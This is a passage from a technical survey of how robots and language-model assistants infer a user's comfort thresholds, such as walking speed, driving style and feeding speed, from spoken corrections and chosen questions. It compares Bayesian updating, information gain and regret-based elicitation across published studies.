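If a driver's comments on similar commands conflict, GPT-4 gives priority to the latest, whereas Bayes' rule would combine them. In the five-value example, if the user says "too fast" at 0.6 and later says that 0.6 is fine, the mean returns to 0.60 and the probability that the threshold is 0.6 rises from 40% to 69%, because a user whose threshold is close to 0.6 would be expected to give mixed answers. A system that follows only the latest comment would treat 0.6 as acceptable until the next complaint. Giving priority to the latest comment is better only if the user's threshold has changed.

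The stored record contains the command, the program and the comment, but not the conditions of the trip, such as the weather or the traffic. If a driver found 40 kilometres per hour too fast in snow, GPT-4 may slow the car on a dry road months later. Similarly, a speed that the driver on the way to urgent care found a little too fast may be much too fast for a trip to the shops.

Cui and colleagues tested the memory with three drivers in a parking lot, where the drivers took over whenever they found the adjusted speed unsatisfactory. The takeover rate is the share of drives in which this happened:

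| Driver | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.29 | 0.18 |

All three rates fell by 38% to 65%. However, a rate of 0.07 is one takeover in about 14 drives and a rate of 0.14 is two, so if driver A made that many drives with each version, a single takeover accounts for the whole improvement. Practice may also have helped, because the memory is empty until a driver has used the system for a while, and by then the driver may have learned which commands work. The rates also don't separate takeovers for speeds that were too high from those for speeds that were too low, so a designer can't use them to work out which way the estimate is still wrong.

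A separate comparison with a simpler system, which reacts to keywords such as "accelerate", suggests that Talk2Drive also gains a good deal from understanding indirect remarks. A system has to recognise such a remark as a correction before it can learn from it. When people in the parking lot gave only mild hints, such as "I feel a bit motion-sick right now", they took over in 67% of drives with the keyword system and 24% with Talk2Drive. For direct commands, the rates were 7% and zero.

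In a follow-up, *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2024) moved a smaller model into the car itself and improved the memory. The new memory stores a description of the scene with each comment and retrieves only the past commands worded most like the new one, instead of the whole history. Similarly worded commands may come from different conditions, but the description can show the model that an old complaint about speed came from a drive in the rain.

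The new model sets six controller parameters that affect how sharply the car accelerates and steers, so it can respond to someone who objects to jerky acceleration but not to the speed. With three participants, the takeover rate was 6.67% with the memory, 24.44% without it and 44.44% with the controller's default settings. These percentages match 3, 11 and 20 takeovers in 45 trips, the total if each person gave five instructions in each of the three driving situations. A drop from 11 takeovers to 3 is harder to attribute to chance than driver A's result, but all the trips came from only three people.

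The same work criticises systems that sort drivers into broad types such as "aggressive" or "conservative", because a driver may not match any of them. *PADriver* (2025) describes a later system, which its developers tested in a simulator, with three modes: fast, normal and slow. A driver who wants something between "normal" and "fast" cannot choose it. The on-board system also relies partly on broad types, since its training examples pair each traffic scene with an aggressive, a moderate and a conservative action. Any finer adjustment to one driver has to come from the memory.

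### Words of degree as step sizes

BRIDGE, a system for robots that touch or feed people, converts a user's spoken correction into multipliers (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*). It starts with a planned arm movement, in which each point on the path has a position, a speed and a force. When the user speaks, the robot pauses and a speech recogniser passes the sentence to the language model GPT-4.1. The model also receives the body part nearest to each point, to identify which elbow the user means, and the most recent exchange, to interpret "a little bit more". It returns the multipliers and a one-sentence reply. The robot resumes with the new values an average of 1.7 seconds after the user finishes speaking.

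A plain "faster" doubles the speed and a plain "slower" halves it. Wang and colleagues chose a factor of 2 because people could easily notice the difference in typical assistive movements. For phrases such as "slightly" or "a lot", they let the model choose a smaller or larger factor, up to about 3. The factors multiply, so saying "faster" twice quadruples the speed, but the arm never exceeds 0.1 metres per second. "Undo that" applies the inverse of the previous factor.

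The words of degree matter because plain commands can reach only a few speeds. If the walking robot used the same scheme and started at 1.0 metres per second, "slower" would take it to 0.5 and "faster" back to 1.0. A user who wanted 0.7 could go back and forth indefinitely. Saying "slightly faster" at 0.5 gets her to 0.7 if the model outputs a factor of 1.4, but if it outputs 1.2, she gets 0.6 and has to speak again. Choosing her words more carefully may not help much if the model distinguishes between them as poorly as the one Tabach tested.

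A user can also limit a change to one part of the body. If she asks the robot to move faster near her wrist, the speed at a distance *d* from the wrist is multiplied by

1 + (*k* − 1) · exp(−*d*² / 2σ²),

where *k* is the factor for her request and σ is 7 centimetres. With *k* at 2, the speed doubles at the wrist, rises by 61% at a distance of 7 centimetres and rises by 14% at 14 centimetres. This lets BRIDGE respect the fact that one person can have different thresholds for different places, without asking her to list them.

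Wang and colleagues tested BRIDGE with 18 adults aged 74 to 90, 16 of whom had no experience with autonomous robots. The robot scratched the participant's forearm, fed them applesauce and wiped their arm with a dry cloth, as in bathing. In the feeding task, participants could set the speed to a comfortable level, and on average they raised it to three or four times its initial value. Two plain requests for more speed would be enough to quadruple it.

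The increase shows that the commands worked, but it can't be used to judge how well the first guess suited these users, because the researchers deliberately made the initial speed slow to encourage adjustments. The average also doesn't show how much participants differed, which a designer would need to know to set the width of a prior for feeding speed. If anyone reached the cap of 0.1 metres per second, they may have preferred a higher speed.

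### When BRIDGE asks instead of acting

Some remarks don't identify which number to multiply. If a user says "this doesn't feel good", she may be objecting to the speed, the force or the position, so BRIDGE leaves the motion unchanged and asks a clarifying question. It did so for 17% of the participants' utterances, some of which may have been unclear only because of speech recognition errors. BRIDGE deliberately asks open questions, without suggesting answers such as "speed" or "pressure". This avoids putting words into the user's mouth but gives her no help if she can't say what is wrong. If her answer is still unclear, BRIDGE asks again.

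Participants also tried a version that made the same adjustments but never spoke. It ignored unclear remarks and resumed the old motion. They rated BRIDGE higher for interactivity, confidence that the robot had understood them and how clearly they could tell what had changed. Ratings of control and task success did not differ significantly. All participants said they preferred BRIDGE, and they valued its questions more consistently than its confirmations. One participant thought the confirmations could become "annoying" over time.

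BRIDGE can also miss a correction by treating it as small talk. The language model's instructions list "I'm sore" among the remarks to ignore, because it contains no request about position, speed or force. But a user who says this during a bath may well expect the robot to press less hard. Talk2Drive does the opposite and treats "I feel a bit motion-sick right now" as a request to drive differently. Ignoring such remarks avoids some unwanted changes, but it is risky with a polite or hesitant person who describes discomfort without asking for anything. Asking a clarifying question would be a reasonable compromise.

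### Approval when nothing has changed

Each participant also tried a control version in which the robot listened and paused but then continued exactly as planned. In the scratching task, where the goal was to move the scratching to a place marked with stickers, at least three-quarters of the task success ratings for this version were 2 or lower on a seven-point scale. In the bathing task, where participants were to adjust the force to their liking, at least three-quarters were 5 or higher, and the ratings did not differ significantly from those for BRIDGE.

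Participants who gave high ratings were not necessarily mistaken, since the robot's initial washing force may already have been comfortable for them. But participants also said they had felt the force change as they had asked, and sometimes the speed in the feeding task, when neither had changed. Wang and colleagues connect this with the illusion of control, in which people believe their actions caused an outcome that those actions did not affect. The robot's pause may have contributed by suggesting that the robot had heard the command and was responding.

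A system learning a user's threshold would naturally treat "that's better" as evidence that the new force is acceptable, which is a serious problem if the force didn't change as intended. Suppose a user asks a robot for less pressure, but a fault keeps the force at 8 newtons instead of lowering it to 4, and she says "that's better". If the system records her approval at 4 newtons, it records approval of a force she has never felt. Recording the measured force would avoid this error.

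Measurement alone doesn't make her approval reliable, though. If she would say "that's better" after any request, whatever the force, the chance of hearing it is the same for every possible threshold, so Bayes' rule leaves the prior unchanged. A designer who assumes that approval is always sincere and accurate will become more certain of her threshold with every polite reply. The designer could test how reliable her approval is by asking again later, when she has not just made a request.

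### What remains at the next session

A correction can adjust the current motion or change what the system does next time. BRIDGE uses corrections to adjust the current motion. Its factors accumulate during a task, but the language model receives only the most recent exchange, and each participant took part in a single session. The system, as Wang and colleagues describe it, does not use a user's corrections to set the starting speed for her next meal. If the robot returns to its slow default, she has to ask for more speed again.

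MIRob's adaptation goes further because a complaint about "little" changes how the network interprets the word in later commands. The change will carry over to the next session if the robot saves the trained weights, with a separate set for each member of the household.

Talk2Drive and its on-board successor keep a separate memory for each user and carry feedback from one trip to the next, but they store it as comments, without an explicit threshold. The language model therefore has to infer suitable settings again for each command, with no stored measure of how certain it should be. This makes it difficult to inspect what the system has learned about a driver, or to tell whether it needs to ask a question.

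With Bayes' rule, the posterior at the end of one session becomes the prior for the next. The walking robot would start tomorrow with the corrected estimate, which has a mean of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.17. The designer should widen the distribution slightly if the user's threshold may have changed between sessions, and keep separate estimates for the corridor and the ramp.

The two approaches can work together. A language model is good at recognising that "I feel a bit motion-sick" is a complaint, and Bayes' rule determines how far a complaint should move an estimate. BRIDGE's commands could also supply evidence. Suppose a user is eating applesauce and the spoon starts at 0.02 metres per second. She says "faster" twice, which raises the speed to 0.08, then "slightly slower", which lowers it to about 0.06, and she makes no further comment during the meal. The last setting resembles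 a dial reading, and a robot that saved it could start the next meal near 0.06 and spare her three commands. It would still have to treat 0.06 as an estimate for applesauce only, because she may want the spoon to move more slowly for hot soup.

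## Choosing which question to ask

After the complaint at 0.6 metres per second, the walking robot's estimate of the elderly user's threshold has a mean of 0.46, but 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 all remain plausible. The robot could carry on at a cautious speed and wait for her next correction, or it could ask her a question. A well-chosen question may narrow the range more than several unplanned corrections. The designer has to decide what form the question takes and which speed it concerns. Some questions are not worth asking, because no answer would change what the robot does.

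### Forms of question

| Form | Example | What the system learns about θ | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership question | "Is this speed too fast?" | Whether θ is probably above or below this speed | Judge one speed |
| Pairwise comparison | "Was this better than the last speed?" | Which speed she prefers, but not whether either is acceptable | Remember the last speed |
| Graded label | "Was that very bad, bad, neutral or good?" | Where the speed lies relative to several boundaries | Use the labels consistently |
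| Request for a number | "What is the fastest I may go?" | A direct estimate of θ | Know the value in some unit |
| Open question | "What is wrong?" | Which scale the complaint concerns, but rarely a value | Put the discomfort into words |

A membership question or a comparison gives at most one bit of information. Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, collected graded labels as well as comparisons from people walking in an exoskeleton. With *r* labels, an answer can give up to log₂(*r*) bits, so four labels allow two bits. Li and colleagues used only four because a longer list is harder to use and makes the answers less reliable. They also expected labels to be noisier than comparisons, because a user has to remember all the earlier gaits to label them consistently, but only the last two to compare them.

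Graded labels also help with vague terms because a label such as "fast but fine" separates the athlete's threshold for "fast" from his threshold for "too fast".

Asking the user for a number could establish her threshold in one answer if she knows the unit, and a dial lets her set it without knowing the unit. An open question, such as those BRIDGE asks, is most useful at the start, before the system knows which scale the complaint is about.

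### What a comparison leaves out

Suppose two users both like 0.5 metres per second best and like other speeds less the further they are from 0.5. One starts to object at 0.6 and the other at 0.9. If the robot asks them "was this better than the last speed?", it gets the same answers from both, however many pairs it tries. It can learn their favourite speed this way, but not the speed at which each starts to object.

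Comparisons between options contain no information about where a user's limit of acceptability lies, unless the designer assumes some link between her favourite option and that limit. The formulas in *ROIAL* show why. Let *f*(*a*) be how much the user likes gait *a*. The chance that she prefers *a* to *b* depends only on the difference *f*(*a*) − *f*(*b*), so adding the same amount to *f* for every gait would leave all her comparisons unchanged. But whether she finds *a* unacceptable depends on whether *f*(*a*) is below a fixed level, and adding to *f* can lift a gait above that level.

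This matters only when a task, such as crossing a road before the lights change, calls for a speed other than her favourite. The robot then needs to know how far above her favourite it may go.

An early system called COSPAR shows how well comparisons find a user's favourite option. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) tested it with three able-bodied volunteers, who each walked 20 trials in an exoskeleton with step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. After each trial, the volunteer compared the gait with the previous one and could also suggest a different step length. "Longer" or "shorter" meant a change of 2 centimetres (20% of the range), and "slightly longer" or "slightly shorter" meant 1 centimetre. COSPAR recorded each suggestion as another comparison, with the suggested step length preferred to the one just tried.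 The designer could give this comparison less weight because the volunteer had not yet felt the suggested gait.

A volunteer's preference between two gaits shows only which of the two is better, while a suggestion such as "shorter" also points to step lengths the system has not tried. In simulations with 100 artificial users, suggestions sped up learning in all three settings tested. After the 20 real trials, each volunteer walked with the step lengths that COSPAR had rated highest, average and lowest, and ranked them without knowing which was which. All three volunteers' rankings matched COSPAR's. Random rankings would all match only once in 216 attempts, but the test was easy because the three step lengths had such different ratings.

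COSPAR chooses each new gait by drawing one plausible set of preferences from its posterior and testing the gait that best fits them, so its trials concentrate near the user's favourite as it learns. This is pleasant for the user but provides little information about the gaits she dislikes. LineCoSpar, the 2020 extension that adjusted six gait features, was also designed to find a favourite.

*ROIAL* added graded labels to find the boundary as well. Its lowest label, "very bad", means the user feels so unsafe or uncomfortable that she never wants to repeat the gait. The line between "very bad" and "bad" is therefore a comfort threshold, though it depends on four gait features instead of a single speed. Three volunteers each labelled 30 gaits, and Li and colleagues then compared the algorithm's predictions with the volunteers' labels for ten more. Most predictions were within one category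 of the volunteer's label, which is a lenient standard with only four categories. To spare the volunteers discomfort, the researchers left out any gait that the algorithm predicted would be "very bad", so the check could not show whether the algorithm had been rejecting gaits that the volunteers would have accepted.

### Expected information gain

Once the designer has settled on membership questions, the robot still has to choose a speed to ask about. It can calculate how much it expects each answer to reduce its uncertainty about θ. For a yes-or-no answer with probability *p*, the uncertainty in bits, called the entropy, is

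H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

This is one bit when *p* is 0.5 and zero when the answer is certain. The expected information gain, a measure that goes back to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley, is

gain(*v*) = H(P("too fast" at *v*)) − Σ P(θ) · H(P("too fast" at *v* | θ)).

The part before the minus sign is the robot's uncertainty about her answer. The sum after it is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew θ, because she answers inconsistently near her threshold. The difference is how much the robot expects to learn about θ from her answer.

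In the five-value example, the complaint at 0.6 left probabilities of about 20%, 35%, 40%, 5% and less than 1% for thresholds of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Suppose the robot now tests 0.4. A user with a threshold of 0.2 would call this too fast 88% of the time, one with a threshold of 0.4 half the time and one with a threshold of 0.6 only 12% of the time. Weighted by the probabilities, the predicted chance of "too fast" is 0.40, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. The uncertainty due to her own inconsistency averages 0.67 bits, so the expected gain is 0.30. The same steps for other speeds give:

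| Speed tested (m/s) | Predicted chance of "too fast" | Uncertainty about the answer (bits) | Part due to her inconsistency (bits) | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

A test between 0.4 and 0.5 is the most informative. A test at 1.0 would give the robot almost no information, because it already expects a complaint. Repeating the question at 0.6 would still provide 0.23 bits, because her first answer there may not have been typical. Even a test at 0.4 removes, on average, only about a sixth of the robot's 1.76 bits of uncertainty about θ.

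The gains at 0.4 and 0.5 are almost equal, so the designer can choose between them for other reasons. Choosing 0.4 is kinder to the user, who is less likely to find it too fast.

Her answer at 0.5 is slightly harder to predict than her answer at 0.4, but slightly less informative, because more of the unpredictability comes from her own inconsistency. Simply picking the speed with the least predictable answer would lose very little information here. The same shortcut loses much more information when a language model chooses among questions on different subjects.

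### Learning only as much as the decision needs

Information gain counts any reduction in uncertainty about θ, even if it makes no difference to what the robot should do. Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani (2009) took a different approach in *Online Feature Elicitation in Interactive Optimization*, illustrated with a system that recommends a car to a buyer who wants a "safe" one. A parent with small children and a family that often drives in the mountains may mean different things by "safe", and no catalogue lists safety in either sense. The system asks membership questions of the form "do you consider this car safe?" and keeps a set *V* of all definitions that fit the answers so far.

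The buyer's utility for car *x* under definition *c* is

*u*(*x*; *c*) = *r*(*x*) + *p* · *c*(*x*),

where *r*(*x*) is the value of its ordinary features, *p* is the extra value of a safe car, and *c*(*x*) is 1 if the definition counts the car as safe and 0 if it doesn't. The system knows *r* and *p* but not *c*. The worst-case regret of recommending *x* is

MR(*x*; *V*) = max over *c* in *V*, max over *x*′ of [*u*(*x*′; *c*) − *u*(*x*; *c*)].

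The worst-case regret of a car *x* is the most the buyer could lose by taking *x* instead of the best available car *x*′, whichever definition in *V* turns out to be hers. The system recommends the car with the lowest worst-case regret and stops asking once that regret is small enough, so it may never learn her full definition. For example, if her definition of safety requires side airbags and every car with side airbags is beyond her budget, the rest of the definition doesn't affect the recommendation.

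Boutilier and colleagues compared ways of choosing the next car to ask about. In a halving strategy, borrowed from research on learning definitions, the system asks about random cars until the buyer calls one safe, then varies that car's features one at a time to find out which are essential. In the current-solution strategy, the system concentrates on two cars, the one it would recommend now and the rival that would cause the most regret under the worst-case definition.

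- If that definition counts both cars as safe, the system asks about the rival. A "yes" proves that the rival is the best choice and reduces the regret to zero, while a "no" eliminates the definition.
- If it counts only the rival as safe, the system asks about the recommended car.
- If it counts neither as safe, the system asks about the rival if some other remaining definition would accept it, and otherwise about the recommended car.

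The researchers tested the strategies on simulated buyers and products with 30 yes-or-no features. When safety was worth 5% of the maximum value of the ordinary features, the current-solution strategy reached the target regret after about five questions, compared with nearly 30 for halving. When safety was worth 50%, it needed about 25, compared with more than 60. (The text describes the target as 80% of the initial regret, but the labels on the graphs describe a reduction of 80%, which is much more demanding.)

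Halving eliminated the regret in ten questions when the buyer first named one car she considered safe, but some regret remained after 100 questions when she didn't. A robot designer can likewise ask the user to set one speed she is happy with before the robot tests anything.

For the walking robot, acceptable speed depends on a single number, θ, the fastest speed the user accepts. Suppose θ lies between 0.4 and 0.8 metres per second, and that an extra metre per second is worth one point, as is avoiding an objection. At 0.4, the robot's speed is certain to be acceptable, and the worst case is that θ is 0.8 and the user travels 0.4 slower than she could. At any higher speed up to 0.8, the worst case is an objection, which loses about one point. The robot should therefore travel at 0.4, with a worst-case regret of 0.4. Asking whether 0.6 is acceptable halves this regret whichever way she answers.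 If she accepts 0.6, the robot can travel at that speed and lose at most 0.2. If she objects, it stays at 0.4, but θ is now known to be below 0.6, so it again loses at most 0.2.

Now suppose she is carrying a full cup of tea that would spill at speeds above 0.3. Every threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 allows 0.3, so the worst-case regret is already zero and no question is worth asking. A robot that maximised information gain would still test speeds around 0.6, because θ is still uncertain.

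The current-solution strategy doesn't work well in this example. The recommended speed is 0.4, the rival is 0.8, and both are acceptable in the worst case where θ is 0.8, so the robot would ask about 0.8. The search ends if she accepts that speed, but if she objects, the robot has ruled out only the top of the range and next asks about a speed just below. It would start with the speeds most likely to alarm her and work down. The strategy suits products with many separate features, and Boutilier and colleagues leave features with continuous values to future work.

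Worst-case regret also requires reliable answers. A single wrong answer removes the buyer's true definition from *V* for good. With the smooth response curve, on the other hand, no answer ever rules out a threshold completely, so the worst case would never improve. A designer can avoid both problems by averaging over the posterior. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, define the expected value of information of a question as

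the expected utility of the best choice after hearing the answer − the expected utility of the best choice now.

This value is zero if the best choice is the same after every possible answer, as with the cup of tea. Vendrov and colleagues note that often only a small part of what a system could learn about a user affects its recommendation.

The 2009 method assumed that the system knew how much the buyer valued safety and every other feature. Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani dropped this assumption in *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility* (2010) and had the system also ask the buyer to compare two cars. Her answers are hard to interpret when her definition of "safe" is also uncertain. She may prefer one car because it has better ordinary features, or because it is the only one she considers safe. After each comparison, the system can ask whether she considers each car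 safe, but then every round takes three questions.

With the most effective strategy in their tests, the system estimated how much of the worst-case regret came from the unknown values and how much from the unknown definition. It asked for a comparison if the values contributed more and a membership question if the definition did. With simulated buyers, this strategy halved the worst-case regret in about 12 questions. The buyer's actual loss fell much faster, to about 2% of its initial level after ten questions, because the system often had a good recommendation long before it could prove that it was good. Sessions tended to begin with comparisons and move on to membership questions. Similarly, a robot could use a few comparisons to find a pleasant speed and ask about the limit only when a task requires something faster.

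### Language models that choose questions

A language model can ask about things no designer listed in advance, but on its own it isn't good at choosing what to ask. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) combines language models with expected information gain. At each turn, the model generates possible answers to the problem, such as names in a guessing game, and discards those that conflict with what the user has already said. It then proposes several questions and estimates how the user would reply to each if a given remaining answer were correct. Ordinary code uses these estimates to calculate each question's expected information gain and selects the question with the highest.

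The researchers tested the method on the game of 20 Questions, with a second language model giving the answers. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had to identify 100 celebrities, the results were:

| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Celebrities identified |
|---|---|
| Simply asked for a good question | 45% |
| Wrote out its reasoning first | 63% |
| Picked the most informative from a list of candidates | 50% |
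| Calculation of how unpredictable the answer is | 64% |
| Calculation of full information gain | 86% |

The candidate questions came from the same procedure as in the full method, so the low score of 50% suggests that the model proposes good questions but doesn't recognise which is best. Discarding possibilities that conflicted with earlier answers also mattered. When the researchers kept the full calculation but skipped this step, letting the model rely on the conversation alone, it identified only 52%. This favours storing an explicit posterior for each user over leaving the model to reread past comments, as Talk2Drive does.

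The difference between 64% and 86% comes from subtracting the uncertainty about the user's answer that would remain even if the system already knew what it was trying to learn. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of a system that asks for a user's favourite ice cream to learn her taste in films. Her answer is hard to predict, but it has nothing to do with films. In their film experiment, a model that asked the questions with the least predictable answers did no better than one that made up its own questions. The full method led to better recommendations after five questions, most clearly when a different kind of model played the user.

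*CLAIM* (2026) describes another way to estimate information gain. Several language models answer the user's request, and the system measures how much their answers differ. It repeats this after a simulated reply to each candidate question and selects the question that reduces the differences most. This works when the models interpret a request differently, but it could fail for a vague term that people interpret differently and the models all interpret the same way. If every model takes "not too fast" to mean 0.8 metres per second, the system will find nothing to clarify, although the elderly user objects at 0.7.

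A system can also ask general questions before specific ones, as in a conversation, instead of calculating the order. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) proposes training a model to do this, for example by asking about a favourite genre before a particular artist. A care robot would first ask whether the user minds the speed or the pressure, and then ask about a value. Choosing questions by information gain would often lead to the same order, because a question about 4 newtons is of little use if the user is objecting to the speed.

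These methods help a system choose among questions, but it also has to decide whether to ask at all. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, which compares the value of asking with the value of acting immediately. For several things the user might want, it simulates her answer to each question and estimates how much better the resulting action would be. It asks only if the estimated improvement outweighs the burden of the question. If the user can correct the system afterwards, REVOIR also counts what the system would learn from the correction.

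The walking robot faces the same choice between asking and acting at 0.4 metres per second, where it expects a 40% chance of an objection. Suppose it would learn as much from asking the user first as from seeing her reaction to the speed. If a correction bothers her three times as much as a question, acting will on average bother her 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 times as much as asking, so the robot should ask. If a correction bothers her only twice as much, the figure is 0.8 and the robot should set off without asking. The robot could therefore have the same posterior for the frail user and the athlete and still need to treat them differently.

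In simulated household tasks, such as preparing breakfast for someone who avoids dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied between 56% and 59% of the user's preferences when it had examples of other users to draw on. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. On ambiguous factual questions, a version of REVOIR that maximised information gain gave answers of similar quality but needed more questions, as did a method that kept asking until it was sufficiently certain. With GPT-5.4-mini, these two methods needed between 1.3 and 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. When the simulated users could correct an answer, REVOIR was the only method tested that reduced the total number of questions and corrections.

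Giving a model more time to think did not substitute for REVOIR. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.4-mini without REVOIR asked very few questions and seemed to use the extra reasoning to compose its answer. Language models played the users in all of these experiments, and a simulated user never gets tired of questions or forgets the last speed. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues name tests with real users as an important next step. REVOIR looks only one step ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful only with a later one.

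### Asking in words or trying the speed

To answer "Would 0.5 metres per second be too fast?", the user has to imagine the speed, but in COSPAR and *ROIAL* the volunteers walked with each gait before judging it. In COSPAR they also decided how long to walk before answering. Neither study measured how much a user's answer to a description would differ from her answer to the real movement.

We can represent this doubt in the information gain formula with a flatter response curve. If imagining a speed halves the steepness α from 10 to 5, the expected gain from a question about 0.4 falls from 0.30 bits to 0.11. One short trial would then be expected to give nearly as much information as three questions in words. Whether the trial is the better choice depends on how unpleasant it is.

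Asking more questions can't correct a consistent bias in a user's answers. If she imagines every speed as gentler than it feels, she will accept speeds in conversation that she rejects on the robot, and each answer will reinforce a threshold estimate that is too high. The designer can reduce this risk by referring to a pace she knows, such as her usual walk to the kitchen, and by using her spoken or written answers only to choose the first trial's starting speed. The trial needs to last long enough for her to judge, since a speed that feels comfortable for five metres may be tiring after fifty.

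## How many corrections and questions it takes

Suppose the walking robot knows only that a new user's threshold lies between 0.2 and 1.6 metres per second, and the designer wants to narrow this to an interval no more than 0.1 wide. If the user never gives a wrong answer, four membership questions are enough. The robot first asks about 0.9, the middle of the range. The answer "too fast" leaves 0.2 to 0.9 and "fine" leaves 0.9 to 1.6, so either answer halves the width from 1.4 to 0.7. Three more questions reduce the width to 0.35, 0.175 and 0.0875. For the elderly user, whose threshold is 0.7, the robot would ask about 0.9, 0.55, 0.725 and 0.64, and end with the interval from 0.64 to 0.725.

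Narrowing a range of width *W* to an interval of width *w* takes log₂(*W*/*w*) error-free answers, rounded up. Here log₂(1.4/0.1) is 3.81, so four answers are enough. Halving the interval to 0.05 takes only one more question, as long as every answer is correct.

### The cost of wrong answers

If one answer in five is wrong, the same four questions lead to the right interval only 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time, because a single wrong answer discards the half of the range that contains θ. The entropy formula used for choosing questions also gives the minimum number of answers the robot now needs. An error-free answer that could equally well have gone either way carries one bit. With a 20% chance of error, it carries

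1 − H(0.2) = 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits.

Identifying one of 14 equally likely intervals takes log₂ 14 = 3.81 bits. At 0.278 bits per answer, that requires a minimum of about 14 answers (3.81 / 0.278 = 13.7).

The calculation assumes that all thresholds in the range are equally likely at the start and that the robot can always find a speed at which it expects "too fast" and "fine" equally often. It also assumes that the error rate is the same at every speed, that one mistake doesn't make another more likely, and that θ stays put while the robot is asking. Even then, 14 is a minimum that a practical method will exceed if the designer wants to be confident of the result. A simple method is to ask each of the four questions several times and go with the majority:

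| Times the robot asks each question | Total answers | Chance of ending in the right interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 41% |
| 3 | 12 | 64% |
| 5 | 20 | 79% |
| 7 | 28 | 87% |
| 9 | 36 | 92% |

Bayes' rule uses the answers more efficiently because the robot can move on when the evidence is strong and go back when later answers cast doubt on an earlier one. Repeating a question also works less well than the table suggests if the user remembers her answer and gives the same answer again.

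The fixed error rate is the least realistic of the assumptions. On the smooth response curve with a steepness α of 10, the user contradicts her threshold less than 2% of the time at a speed 0.4 metres per second away from it, 20% of the time at 0.14 away and 38% of the time at 0.05 away. The first few questions are therefore easy, and most of the effort goes into the last tenth of a metre per second. An answer at a speed close to θ adds at most α²/4 to the precision of the estimate (one divided by its variance), so reaching a standard error of *s* takes at least

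*n* = 4 / (α² *s*²)

answers. With α at 10, a standard error of 0.05 takes 16 answers, close to the 14 above, and a standard error of 0.025 takes 64. With error-free answers, doubling the precision cost one extra question, but here it quadruples the total. A user whose curve is twice as steep needs only a quarter as many answers for the same precision.

Corrections often carry less information than this, because the robot doesn't plan the speeds that provoke them. In the five-value example, one question at 0.4 metres per second has about the same expected gain as ten corrections at 1.0. Dial settings can carry more information. If the user's settings scatter by 0.1 metres per second around a point at a known distance below θ, each one adds 1/0.1² = 100 to the precision, compared with 25 for the best possible yes-or-no answer. Four settings would then add as much precision as 16 such answers.

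### Staircases and QUEST

Psychophysicists, who study how people perceive physical stimuli, have long estimated thresholds from yes-or-no answers. In a common method called the staircase, the experimenter lowers the stimulus after one answer and raises it after the other, until the level moves back and forth around the threshold. If the walking robot started at 1.0 metres per second and changed speed in steps of 0.2, the elderly user would typically say "too fast" at 1.0 and 0.8, "fine" at 0.6, "too fast" at 0.8 and "fine" at 0.6 again. The average of the speeds at which the direction reverses is about 0.7.

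This staircase settles at the speed where the user objects half the time. If the robot speeds up only after two consecutive answers of "fine", it settles where the chance of two in a row is one half, which means the user says "fine" 71% of the time and objects 29% of the time. A staircase needs no prior and doesn't assume how steep the curve is, but each step uses only the last few answers.

QUEST, which the psychologists Andrew Watson and Denis Pelli published in 1983, uses the responses from all earlier trials. After each trial, it updates a prior over the threshold with Bayes' rule and sets the next trial at the currently most probable threshold. It assumes that the experimenter already knows the steepness of the curve relating stimulus strength to response probability.

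Learning the steepness as well takes many more answers. In 1999, Leonid Kontsevich and Christopher Tyler described a method that estimates both the threshold and the steepness, choosing each stimulus by expected information gain. They reported that it needed fewer than 30 trials to estimate a threshold to within about 23%, but around 300 to estimate the steepness equally well. In their task, a person who perceives nothing still guesses right half the time, so a robot that asks "is this too fast?" might need fewer trials. The large difference is still a good reason for a designer to take the steepness α from earlier users and use the new user's answers to estimate the threshold θ.

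### Counts from exoskeleton studies

Some of the best evidence on how many answers people give comes from wearable robots. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tuned a hip exoskeleton and compared the number of answers it took with the numbers in earlier work, including *Preference-based assistance optimization for lifting and lowering with a soft back exosuit* (Arens and colleagues, 2025) and *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons* (Lee and colleagues, 2023). *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri, 2025) tried a shorter procedure on another hip device. *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used no learning algorithm and gave each participant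 a remote control with a thumbstick.

| Study | Parameters | What each user did | How the result held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker and colleagues, COSPAR | 1 | 20 trials | Blind rankings matched the estimates |
| Arens and colleagues | 2 | 12 comparisons per block | Preferred settings were consistent within each user |
| Lee and colleagues | 4 | Fewer than 50 comparisons | Users chose it over random settings 88% of the time |
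| Schäfer and colleagues | 4 | Tried 16 to 111 settings, median 30.5 | Users stopped when satisfied |
| Ramella and colleagues | 6 | 12 comparisons | Most users kept their choice, but four of eight did not when rise times changed |
| Liu and colleagues | 6 | 20 comparisons | Users chose it over random settings 90.7% of the time |

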